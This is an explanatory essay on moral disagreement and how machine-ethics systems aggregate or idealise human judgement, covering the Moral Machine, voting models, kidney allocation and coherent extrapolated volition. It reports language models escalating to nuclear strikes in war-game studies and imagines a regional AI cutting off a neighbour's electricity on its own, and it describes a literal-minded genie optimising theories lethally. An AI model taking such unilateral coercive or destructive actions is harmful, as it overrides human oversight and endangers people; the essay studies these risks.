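The hospital could find out by other means. It could give each doctor the same files twice, as it would to measure noise. If each agrees with herself on 90 per cent of them but the two agree with each other on only 70 per cent, the gap comes from lasting differences between them. The hospital could then show both doctors the survival figures and let each read about the other's patients. Any disagreement that remains is about values, or rests on a mistake that nobody has spotted. (Whether it would survive unlimited reflection is a separate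 question, which comes up below.)

The distinction matters because averaging treats all three cases as noise. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) quotes the hope, from an earlier paper by Conitzer and others, that individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" will cancel out when a system combines many people's views. Many of them should, but idiosyncratic moral insights cancel out too. In 1700, an English abolitionist's opinion of slavery would have looked like an idiosyncratic mistake.

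### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

The largest attempt to record moral disagreement is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare. It collected roughly forty million decisions from users in over two hundred countries, according to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). In each session, a user saw 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied in size, in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Their members were drawn from twenty kinds of character, including pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs.

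Because the website varied these features at random, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). Across the world, users tended to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for people over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which included most of Latin America.

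The users had chosen to take part, and most were men with a college education in their twenties or thirties, so a country's result describes its Moral Machine users more than its population. The survey also made users choose whom to kill, so a user choosing between a man and a woman couldn't answer that sex should not matter. When the psychologists Bigman and Gray later let people say that a car should ignore features such as sex and social status, most took that option.

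Researchers set up the website to find out how people judge such cases. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the survey, saw that the data could also be used to make the decisions. They argued that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, but someone still has to decide what a car with failed brakes should do. Their system would hold a vote only if every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law didn't settle the choice.

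It works in four steps.

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million users.
2. For each user, a program finds the 23 weights that best explain the choices, one for each feature of an outcome. Adding up the weighted features gives each outcome a score for that user.
3. The program averages all the users' weights into one set.
4. In an emergency, the car picks the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

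The third step is there for speed, since a car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, but averaging them can overrule a majority. Suppose three voters are choosing between two outcomes, A and B. The chance that a voter picks A depends on A's lead in her score. With a lead of 1 she picks A about 84 per cent of the time, and with a lead of −3 she almost always picks B. If the first two voters give A a lead of 1 and the third gives it −3, two out of three prefer A, but the average lead is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, so the car chooses B.

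The third voter wins because her choices are so predictable. That may be because she cares more than the others do, or she may just be more rigid, and the model can't distinguish the two. The same feature has a good side, since a user who clicked at random will get small weights and have little influence. In practice the problem seems to be rare. On 3,000 test cases, the averaged weights picked the same outcome as a fuller count of users' preferences 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. (This tests the shortcut, and says nothing about whether either method gives the right answer.)

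Averaging also hides how divided people are. If half the voters give A a lead of 3 and the other half give it −3, the average is zero, as it would be if nobody cared which outcome the car chose. Voting rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in their model the highest-scoring outcome is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. However, this result applies only after the program has replaced 1.3 million people with a single imaginary voter who has their average weights. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using several such voters for different parts of the population, which would keep more of the disagreement but leave open how to settle it.

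They acknowledge other limits. Users answered about 14 questions each on average, and in tests with simulated voters, even 30 answers per voter gave the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time. They also doubt that sex and profession should help to decide who lives. They think much of the noise from careless answers cancels out in the averaging, though a prejudice shared by most users would not.

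They also warn against reading a vote as a measure of value. Researchers on a related project asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, and used the answers to break ties over who should get a transplant. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, nearly all of them might think the young patient's life is worth slightly more, rather than nine times as much.

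*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how the survey could also serve as a benchmark that scores a program by how close its decisions come to the users' combined answers. As with Delphi, a perfect score would show that the program agrees with the people who happened to answer.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose the hospital avoids averaging and simply lets the majority decide each question. Patient A has the last bed and patient B needs it. Shah, Moore and a third doctor, Reid, agree that the hospital should move A out only if B would gain far more from the bed and it is permissible to take a bed from one patient for that reason. They vote as follows:

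| | Would B gain far more? | Is it permissible to take A's bed for that reason? | Move A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moore | Yes | No | No |
| Reid | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgements contradict each other even though each doctor's own judgements are consistent. A majority accepts that each condition for moving A is met, and a majority agrees that meeting both is enough, but a majority also opposes moving A.

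A system that copies the doctors' verdicts will leave A in the bed, while one that copies their answers on the two conditions will move A out. Either system could be described as following the majority. A language model trained on everything the doctors write will be exposed to all three majority views, so its answer may depend on which question a user asks first.

Better data won't fix this, because nobody misreported anything. The philosophers List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected like this, no procedure can treat all judges alike, decide every question by the same rule and guarantee consistent answers whatever the judges think. The hospital has to drop one of these requirements. It could let the votes on the conditions decide, which would make its reasons public and let doctors check them, but in this example it would then move A out of bed against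 the wishes of two out of three doctors.

Separating the columns also helps the hospital see which disagreements evidence could resolve. The first question is factual, so Reid may change her mind when she sees B's test results. The second is a dispute about values (the distinction behind omission bias), and no test result will settle it. If the hospital counts only votes on verdicts, it can't tell that Moore and Reid said "no" for unrelated reasons.

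### Whose verdicts win

A simpler solution is to copy one side. The hospital could train its system on Moore's decisions, or on those of everyone who agrees with her. The result would be more consistent than an average and easier to explain.

Patients over eighty lose the most. They lose a bed, and probably nobody asked for their opinion, whereas Shah can make her losing argument again at the next staff meeting. If the same group wins every disputed question, from age to disability to the treatment of animals, everyone else will find it much harder to see the system as theirs.

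Developers often choose a group without meaning to. Delphi's makers used American crowd workers because those workers were available to hire, and the Moral Machine's users were people interested in that sort of website. Counting each user equally gives more weight to countries with more users. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead treats each of 137 countries as one voter whose weights are fitted to its users' answers, so a country of one million people counts as much as a country of one billion. Neither method is neutral, and we could not determine which to use by surveying the same people.

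Another way to choose is to ask the people the decision affects. A system for a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food learned from a few dozen people, including donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of the organisations that receive the food. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These participants knew what they were choosing between. But somebody had to decide who counted as affected, and in other disputes that is the main disagreement. In farming policy, for example, most lists of those affected leave out pigs.

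### One system for each group

People who expect to lose under a shared system may prefer to build their own. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, Greene explains why groups with different moralities might fight even if all of them are decent. In his parable, several tribes of herders live around a forest, and each has its own working system for sharing land and animals. Then the forest burns down, grass grows in its place, and the tribes move in and start fighting over how to run the new pasture. Greene thinks moral feeling evolved to help people cooperate within a group. Between groups it can make conflict worse, because each side believes it is defending what is right.

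Machines that copy human moral judgement could scale up moral disagreement. For example, two regions might share a river. Farmers upstream believe that whoever used the water first has a right to it, while townspeople downstream believe that it should go where the need is greatest.

1. Each region trains a system on its own residents' verdicts and lets it run the region's dams, contracts and power lines. Each system does well in tests, because the testers share its views.
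2. A drought comes. The upstream system keeps the water, as its people's principle says it may, and the downstream system classifies this as theft.
3. The downstream system cuts off the farms' electricity within minutes. In earlier droughts, two engineers would have spent a week on the telephone.
4. The upstream system could offer to share the water, but its raters dislike settlements that give away what they consider theirs, so training makes such offers rarer.
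5. Each region reads the record of what the other's system did and judges its neighbours more harshly. Those verdicts train the next version.

Price and Vold worry that we might "find ourselves at the mercy of some other tribe's AI". This happens to the farmers at the third step, even if neither system exaggerates its people's views or makes a factual mistake.

The first two of these steps follow almost directly from copying. The fourth is plausible, since people in the flattery experiments gave higher ratings to models that took their side. But ordinary moral judgement also includes a dislike of violence, a habit of keeping promises and a fair amount of respect for people who compromise, and a faithful copy would include these too. The systems might even find a trade that angry people would miss, such as water in spring for electricity in summer. Whether machines on opposite sides would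 retaliate or bargain is partly an empirical question.

### War games

The closest tests come from simulated wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of one language model in charge of eight invented nations for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran this with five models and three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack, and one with no prior incident. They scored each action from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

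All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral situation, and none of their escalation scores reliably fell over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions or less in the four models with preference training, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions, in one case with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues expected this version to answer erratically, so its results are weak evidence of how a system that copies human writing would behave.

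Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models. One possible reason is that scholars of international relations write mostly about how conflicts escalate, so models trained on their work see many accounts of crises that got worse and few of routine diplomacy. Rivera and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, the models were copying what scholars find interesting, which is a poor guide to what diplomats do or approve of.

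In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. Claude reached the level of using battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

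The games pushed the players towards conflict, which weakens the comparison with the river case. In some scenarios, a leader was told that it would lose its allies if it backed down, or that its regime might fall, and one of the two leaders was written as a risk-taker. Small changes also had large effects. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won three quarters of its games when there was one. A model whose behaviour changes this much with a deadline probably isn't acting on a settled moral outlook. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but two of those were accidents in which the game replaced GPT-5.2's already extreme choice with a worse one.

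Models appear less warlike in the most recent of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios written by experts, putting each of 9,514 versions of the questions to every model five times. In a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, although the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. A model's five answers to a crisis question all matched only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

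The fixed list of answers may also have hidden some willingness to bargain. In a smaller test, the models could reject the options and propose something else. They did this in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or not, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

Jensen and colleagues also varied which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that may reflect the countries' real policies, which often came up in the models' answers. A model's country of origin predicted little about its recommendations. Of the Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often. So rival groups might not need to train separate systems to get different advice. Two governments could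 use the same model and each specify which country it was advising.

None of these studies trained a model on one group's moral verdicts and set it against a model trained on another's. Rivera and colleagues' eight nations all ran on the same model, so differences in training could not have made them disagree about right and wrong. Their different goals were enough to cause conflict. Similarly, when Payne had Claude play against itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. The war games therefore give some reason to fear systems that serve rival groups, but little evidence that moral disagreement is what makes them dangerous. Even if everyone on the river agreed that water should go where the need is greatest, two systems serving different groups could still fight over which group needed it most.

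Models might behave better or worse in real use than they did in Payne's tests, where nobody died when they made a mistake and there were no government instructions, intelligence reports or human commander. Jensen and colleagues put their questions only to models, so their results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human advisers would be. They do cite a war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

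### A model that works for both sides

A system that can predict each side's views can also look for something both would accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked the top statement from the predicted rankings. The members criticised it, and the first model used their criticisms to revise it.

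Over 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the exercise. The successful statements kept to the majority's position but included points from the people who disagreed with it.

This system also imitates people, since it learns to predict what each group member would prefer. But it uses the predictions to search for a statement that nobody had written, and the members can reject the result. That avoids much of what goes wrong with averaging. Because the system keeps a separate prediction for each person, it doesn't treat a group split between two extremes as indifferent.

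*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a more modest result that may matter more for moral disagreement. In a randomised trial, one person in a divisive online political conversation was given an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. Their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. If these effects last, machines could make a disagreement less dangerous without deciding it.

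The experiments were easier than many real disputes because people had agreed to talk and could approve a statement without giving up any water. A statement can also win support by being vague. Shah and Moore might both sign one saying that age should matter "where clinically appropriate" and go on deciding as before. The mediator also worked for neither side, whereas a system owned by the farmers could use the same predictions of what townspeople will accept to find the worst deal the townspeople would sign.

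### Fairness, votes and leaving it to people

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that engineers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept as fair, rather than try to find the true morality and build it into machines. He suggests starting from values, such as human rights, that many traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or combining their views by a vote. This would let the farmers and the townspeople share one system without first agreeing on who owns the water.

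The main difficulty is that people disagree about fairness too. The farmers may say that a procedure is fair only if it starts from existing rights, and the townspeople that it is fair only if everyone has an equal say. Somebody also has to run the procedure, and a company that chooses the questions, the participants and what to do with the answers has made many of the decisions before anyone votes. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. The paper encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

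Other researchers want systems to preserve the disagreement. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can do this. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, take on a particular outlook when a user asks for it, or give each answer as often as a given population would. The first is attractive for a chatbot. A woman who asks whether she should report her brother to the police may be better served by the best arguments on each side than by the majority's verdict, which training tends to overrepresent.

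The first method is less useful to the hospital, which can't act on a range of answers when it has to decide who gets a bed. The second would let each hospital choose its own outlook, and rival groups would each end up with their own system. The third would admit an eighty-year-old at random, as often as the doctors as a group would have done. Admission would again depend on chance, as it did when it depended on which doctor was on shift, though at least the hospital would be open about it. None of the methods separates values from errors. Somebody still has to decide which answers are "reasonable", and in 1800 people would probably have included a defence of slavery.

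Conitzer and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), argue that developers who combine many people's ratings are already running a kind of election, usually without thinking about the rules. They can learn what different rules do from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The hospital could have used it to foresee its contradictory majorities. The theory's best-known result, proved by Kenneth Arrow in 1951, is that with three or more options, no way of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Developers still have to choose which condition to give up and who gets a vote, and those are partly moral choices on which people disagree.

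The most cautious response is to keep machines out of such disputes. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, in a joint paper (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*), say there may be cases in which people don't want machines to make ethical decisions and act on them. They recommend keeping humans in the loop where "the ethics is not agreed upon". This would prevent the third step on the river, because the downstream system would have to call an engineer before cutting off anyone's electricity.

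In the same paper, Byford objects that in some jobs, such as driving, people can't react fast enough to take over. If a car's brakes fail, waiting for a consensus amounts to choosing to go straight on. Rosas adds that when moral views conflict, the losing side is likely to call any decision unethical, and he would have the machine follow the law. That gives the car a rule, but the law may not cover the dispute or may itself be what people disagree about.

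Agreement is also a poor test of whether a verdict is safe to automate. In a society that took slavery for granted, the Andersons' advice would have let a machine return escaped slaves on its own until abolitionists made the question controversial.

The advice is easier to follow when a dispute is known and there is time to ask. The hospital's system could estimate each patient's chance of survival and let the doctor on duty decide how much age should count. Shah and Moore would then work from the same figures, but how an eighty-year-old fared would again depend on which of them was on shift.

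## Building on a moral theory or on idealised human judgement

The hospital may decide not to copy Shah, Moore or a mixture of the two. It could instead give its system a moral theory to apply to each case, or have the system predict what the doctors would say if they knew more and were less tired. Both plans avoid some errors that copying would preserve, but people have to choose the theory or describe the improved doctors, and they can get that wrong too.

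### A principle learned from ethicists

The Andersons, who want machines to act on their own only where ethicists agree, have tried to turn that agreement into a program. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2009) argue that no single-principle theory is good enough. Utilitarianism can justify sacrificing one person for the greater good, and critics accuse Kant's theory of ignoring consequences. The Andersons prefer the approach of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, each of which a stronger duty can override in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. The Andersons object that intuitions differ, and that people tend to emphasise whichever duty lets them do what they want.

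They therefore had a program learn how the duties combine in one common dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. In one example, a patient turns down an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he may develop complications, which would probably be mild. The scores are:

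| | Respecting autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up each row gives 0 for accepting and 1 for trying again. According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so the program can't just add up the scores.

The dilemma has 18 possible versions on these scales. The Andersons gave the program the right answers to four, and it found a rule that also gave the right answers to the other 14. The rule is that a doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would let the patient come to any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. So if the same man turned down the antibiotic because he was frightened and hadn't taken in what the doctor said, she should try again. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this rule before, although ethicists' verdicts implied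 it. They used it in an advice program for medical dilemmas and in a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal.

A doctor can read the rule and dispute it, and it works the same way at any hour. But the "right answers" are verdicts on which bioethicists agree. If those ethicists share a mistake, the rule repeats it, and testing the rule on the other 14 cases won't reveal it. Ethicists who have argued about such cases for years are probably better judges than crowd workers who spend a few seconds on them. The Andersons cite the rejection of slavery as an example of moral consensus, but a consensus of European moralists in 1700 would have been a less reliable guide on slavery.

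Someone also has to score the cases. The program's answer can depend on whether a refusal counts as "fully autonomous" when it comes from a religion the patient was raised in, and the program can't determine that. The scoring also involves a position on omission bias, because letting a patient come to harm violates the same duty as harming him. A deontologist who thinks killing is worse than letting die would want to score the two separately. The Andersons planned to add a duty, or a finer scale, whenever ethicists recommended different actions in two cases with the same scores. This would capture the distinctions that ethicists draw, including any mistaken ones.

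### The Golem Genie

Someone who distrusts the ethicists' intuitions could choose a theory and stick to it whatever it implies. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) shows the danger of this with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and permanently enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. If people haven't supplied the principles by then, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

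Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has enormous power and takes every instruction literally. They expect familiar theories to produce results like these:

- If the theory is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving the most pleasant possible experience.
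- If the theory is to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone.
- If the theory is to satisfy people's desires, it rewires them to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, which is easier than satisfying the conflicting desires they have now.
- If the theory is a rule such as "do not harm humans", somebody must define "harm" and "humans", and a definition of harm as pain leads back to the problems with pleasure.

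The genie stands for a machine far more capable than people, but a weak system can also follow an instruction too literally. If the hospital told its system to minimise deaths in intensive care, the system could do so by admitting only patients who would have survived anyway.

The worry that a machine will interpret a moral theory too literally is now less convincing than the worry that the theory itself has repugnant implications. Delphi, a small system by current standards, could already handle small changes of context even though nobody had defined "harm" for it. A machine that has learned from ordinary language may understand quite well what people mean by a principle, though it might still not act on that understanding. But even perfect understanding would not remove the second problem. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters may have to agree that a universe of tiny happy minds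 would be better than this one.

Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence against that theory is people's negative reaction to such a universe. Most readers will share the reaction, but it is a human moral judgement, and the reason for using a theory was to avoid relying on those. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, the psychologists Caviola and Greene ask whether the problem lies with utilitarianism or with people's intuitions when the two conflict. In a slaveholding society, the principle that everyone's suffering counts equally would have implied that slaves should go free, and many respectable people would have considered that a decisive objection to the principle. So if people may reject any theory whose implications they dislike, their errors can return when they choose the theory, but forbidding them to do so leaves them with no protection from an error in the theory itself.

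### What a theory leaves open

Choosing utilitarianism doesn't fully specify how a machine should judge acts. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) examine the "free variables" of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, meaning the details on which supporters of these theories disagree. A summary in *Moral divergence*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives several examples. People who want to maximise pleasure disagree about how much each kind of experience is worth. Those who want to satisfy preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it has to come true or the person only has to believe that it has. Both groups need a way to compare and combine different people's welfare.

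One setting in a utilitarian machine can determine whether people live or die. Suppose a town has 100 healthy people with a welfare score of 70 each, and ten chronically ill people who will score 40 each if the hospital keeps them alive. Treating them raises the town's total from 7,000 to 7,400 but lowers the average from 70 to about 67. A machine that maximises total welfare therefore treats them, while one that maximises the average welfare of those still alive lets them die. A programmer could switch between the two by changing one line of code.

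Hardly any human utilitarian would let the ten patients die, whatever she had written about average welfare. Human consequentialists with different theories seem to recommend roughly similar actions, but Shulman and colleagues think it would be a mistake to infer that a theory's settings don't matter much. If people mostly justify their intuitions after the fact, as Greene also argues, a machine with an explicit theory would have the justifications without the intuitions. The decency of human utilitarians is therefore poor evidence about how a utilitarian machine would behave.

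Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. They doubt that philosophers will agree on a theory through debate alone, and they worry that a machine that learns from examples will generalise badly. Psychology can help identify unreliable verdicts, as Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment did. But Berker's objection to Greene still applies, because somebody has to judge which causes of a verdict are good reasons.

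### Rules that are too strict or too loose

Even after people have agreed on a theory and all its settings, a machine still has to interpret the words. Arvan describes a trilemma, in which all three options are bad. If programmers define every term strictly, the machine will apply its principle even where people would make an exception. If they let the machine interpret the terms, it may find a reading nobody intended. If it learns the meaning from how people behave, it becomes unpredictable and picks up their failings, probably in the magnified form he fears.

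Arvan takes his illustrations from the science fiction film *I, Robot*. A robot at a car crash saves a detective instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. Later, a supercomputer interprets the law against harming humans as an instruction to protect humanity, and enslaves people for their own good. The first example is less clear than the second, because a utilitarian might say the robot did the right thing, although the detective thinks any decent person would have saved the child. Calling a rule too strict requires a view about which exceptions are justified, so human judgement is again the test. Arvan answers that his case doesn't rest on popular opinion alone, and that there are deeper reasons why people's moral language is flexible.

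He also applies the trilemma to GenEth, a more general system that the Andersons published in 2014. Ethicists give it principles for a particular activity, such as staying in lane and preventing imminent harm when driving, and the program extends them to new cases. Ethicists may disagree about which principles to supply and what counts as "imminent".

His own solution is imagining and negotiating, which he wants machines to take over from people. For example, someone tempted to break a promise might imagine having to explain herself to her friend next week, and the friend might later persuade her that the promise covered more than she had thought. He expects machines to do this better because they have more processing power.

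Greater speed could plausibly help correct errors that come from not thinking far enough ahead, as in Kanwal and colleagues' moderator example. It is less likely to correct errors about whose reactions matter. A planter in 1800 could have imagined in perfect detail how all his neighbours would respond to his treatment of his slaves and met few objections, because the slaves had no part in the negotiation. A machine's speed would not help correct this error unless the machine also included the slaves.

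### Ideal observers and reflective equilibrium

The other plan begins with human judgement and tries to remove its flaws. In the early 1950s, the American philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer in detail. She knows all the non-moral facts, has no stake in the outcome, and can vividly imagine how each person involved experiences the situation. She feels no particular emotions towards any of them and always reacts the same way to the same case. She is otherwise a normal human being.

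On Firth's theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. If two patients needed a hospital's last bed, she would know who was likely to survive, and would picture both families' grief as clearly as if she had met them. She would not be related to either patient or angry with the one who had been driving drunk. These qualities remove errors that the doctors make. Her knowledge rules out the false belief that nobody over eighty survives, and her consistency rules out deciding differently at four in the morning. But she is otherwise normal, so if normal people have a mistaken value that doesn't depend on ignorance or self-interest, she may have it too.

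Nobody can consult such an observer, but people can work towards reflective equilibrium step by step:

1. Collect considered moral verdicts, like those that Rawls started from.
2. Look for a principle that would explain them.
3. Apply the principle to new cases.
4. If it conflicts with a verdict, decide whether to change the principle or give up the verdict.
5. Continue until the principles and verdicts fit together.

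For example, Moore is confident that a patient of thirty should get a bed before one of eighty, so she tries the principle that beds should go to whoever will gain the most years of life. Then she considers two men of forty, one of whom has a disability that shortens his life expectancy by ten years. Under her principle, the disabled man always comes second, which she finds unacceptable. She changes it to favour whoever has lived fewer years so far. The two men now rank equally, and the thirty-year-old still comes before the eighty-year-old. But the new principle also puts a man of thirty ahead of a man of thirty-one, so she adds that small differences don't count.

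The fourth step can remove a shared error because it lets Moore give up a verdict as well as a principle. The Andersons say that Rawls inspired their method, but their program changes only the principle. It searches for a rule that fits the ethicists' verdicts and never flags a verdict as wrong.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He intended it as the goal of the first AI system able to improve itself beyond human control. Muehlhauser and Helm quote his definition, which he himself calls poetic. Taken in order, it asks a machine to do the following:

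1. Work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.
2. Adjust this for their wishes about themselves, as if they were "more the people we wished we were".
3. Let the imagined people develop further in one another's company, as if they "had grown up farther together".
4. Act on the wishes that converge and are compatible with one another.
5. Throughout, predict and interpret these wishes in the way people would want.

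The second step relies on people having desires about their desires. In one of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want it. A system that learned from her choices would bring her cake, while one that extrapolated her wishes might help her stop wanting it.

Muehlhauser and Helm think such approaches are promising. Extrapolation can remove contradictions between a person's wishes, and it allows for moral progress, whereas a machine built on present values would keep them as they were when it was switched on. An adviser built in 1800 on what people would think if they knew more might have told the Liverpool clerk to resign.

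Yudkowsky's definition describes the result he wants without giving a way to calculate it. Muehlhauser and Helm list open questions about nearly every step, including which method of extrapolation to use, whose wishes to include and whether a computer could do the work. They consider the phrase about growing up together especially vulnerable, because people change one another in many ways and the machine would need a way to identify which kind of shared upbringing counts as an improvement. The last step has a similar problem. If it refers to people's present wishes about how their wishes should be extrapolated, those may be as confused as the rest. If it refers to their improved wishes, the machine needs the result before it can begin.

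They do suggest starting with the brain system that plans towards goals, which neuroscientists distinguish from an older one that repeats whatever worked before. Someone's choices may look inconsistent because the two systems compete, and the planning system on its own may have fairly consistent values that a computer could learn. Learning only those values would help to remove habits, but people can also plan consistently towards cruel goals.

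### Who should get the kidney

The most practical attempt to idealise human judgement concerns kidney transplants. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a surgeon who learned at three in the morning that a donor had died. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their files, and presumably liked some of them more than others. A system that copied his choice would copy any errors these conditions caused. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what he would have chosen if he had been alert, informed and impartial.

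They begin by surveying people about which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney. They then remove duplicates, add features that ethicists have suggested and check the list with new participants. In their preliminary results, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and several other features should not count. Almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list, the chance of success, age and life expectancy should count. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and whether a patient has children or elderly relatives to look after.

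Next, they show people pairs of patients in which the features conflict. One patient might have waited longer, for example, while the other has more children. People choose a patient or flip a coin, and a program learns a separate model of each person's choices. (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask about cases instead of asking directly for weights because people seem to know which features matter better than they know how much, as Dawes also found.)

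An early version of the algorithm stopped at roughly this point, using the answers of 289 online workers who compared types of kidney patient. According to The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, it favours young patients who drink occasionally and haven't had cancer. The researchers pointed out that panels of human experts also put older, sicker patients further down the list. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds the algorithm heartless, but it doesn't show that the algorithm or the experts are right.

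Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg then propose to correct the models for three sources of error.

To correct for ignorance, researchers give different people no information, some or a lot, and measure how their verdicts change. The model can then predict what a poorly informed person would say if she knew more. The idea comes from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that they say confirmed this.

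To detect confusion, researchers vary how much people have to consider at once, for instance by describing patients with three, six or nine features. If someone gives great weight to a patient's drinking only when comparing nine features, she may be overwhelmed, and the model can predict her choice in a simpler case. Researchers can correct for the order and wording of questions in a similar way.

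To reduce bias, the researchers give the model no information about features that people say should not count. Other features, such as a patient's postcode, can still reveal race or wealth. So the researchers would also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get a kidney, and correct any difference that remains.

The surgeon would then have a second opinion based on his own values. If the model's answer matched his, he could be more confident, and if it didn't, he could think again or call a colleague. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they haven't tested all of these corrections, that the experiments would be rough, and that it can be hard to tell confusion from good sense. For example, drinking might reasonably matter more when the other eight features show that a patient has already lost one transplanted kidney to it.

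### How well the models capture people's reasoning

A model has to represent somebody's judgement before it can correct it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can do this, using interviews with 20 Americans about kidney patients. The researchers include Sinnott-Armstrong and others from the kidney project, so they had no obvious motive to make their own approach look difficult.

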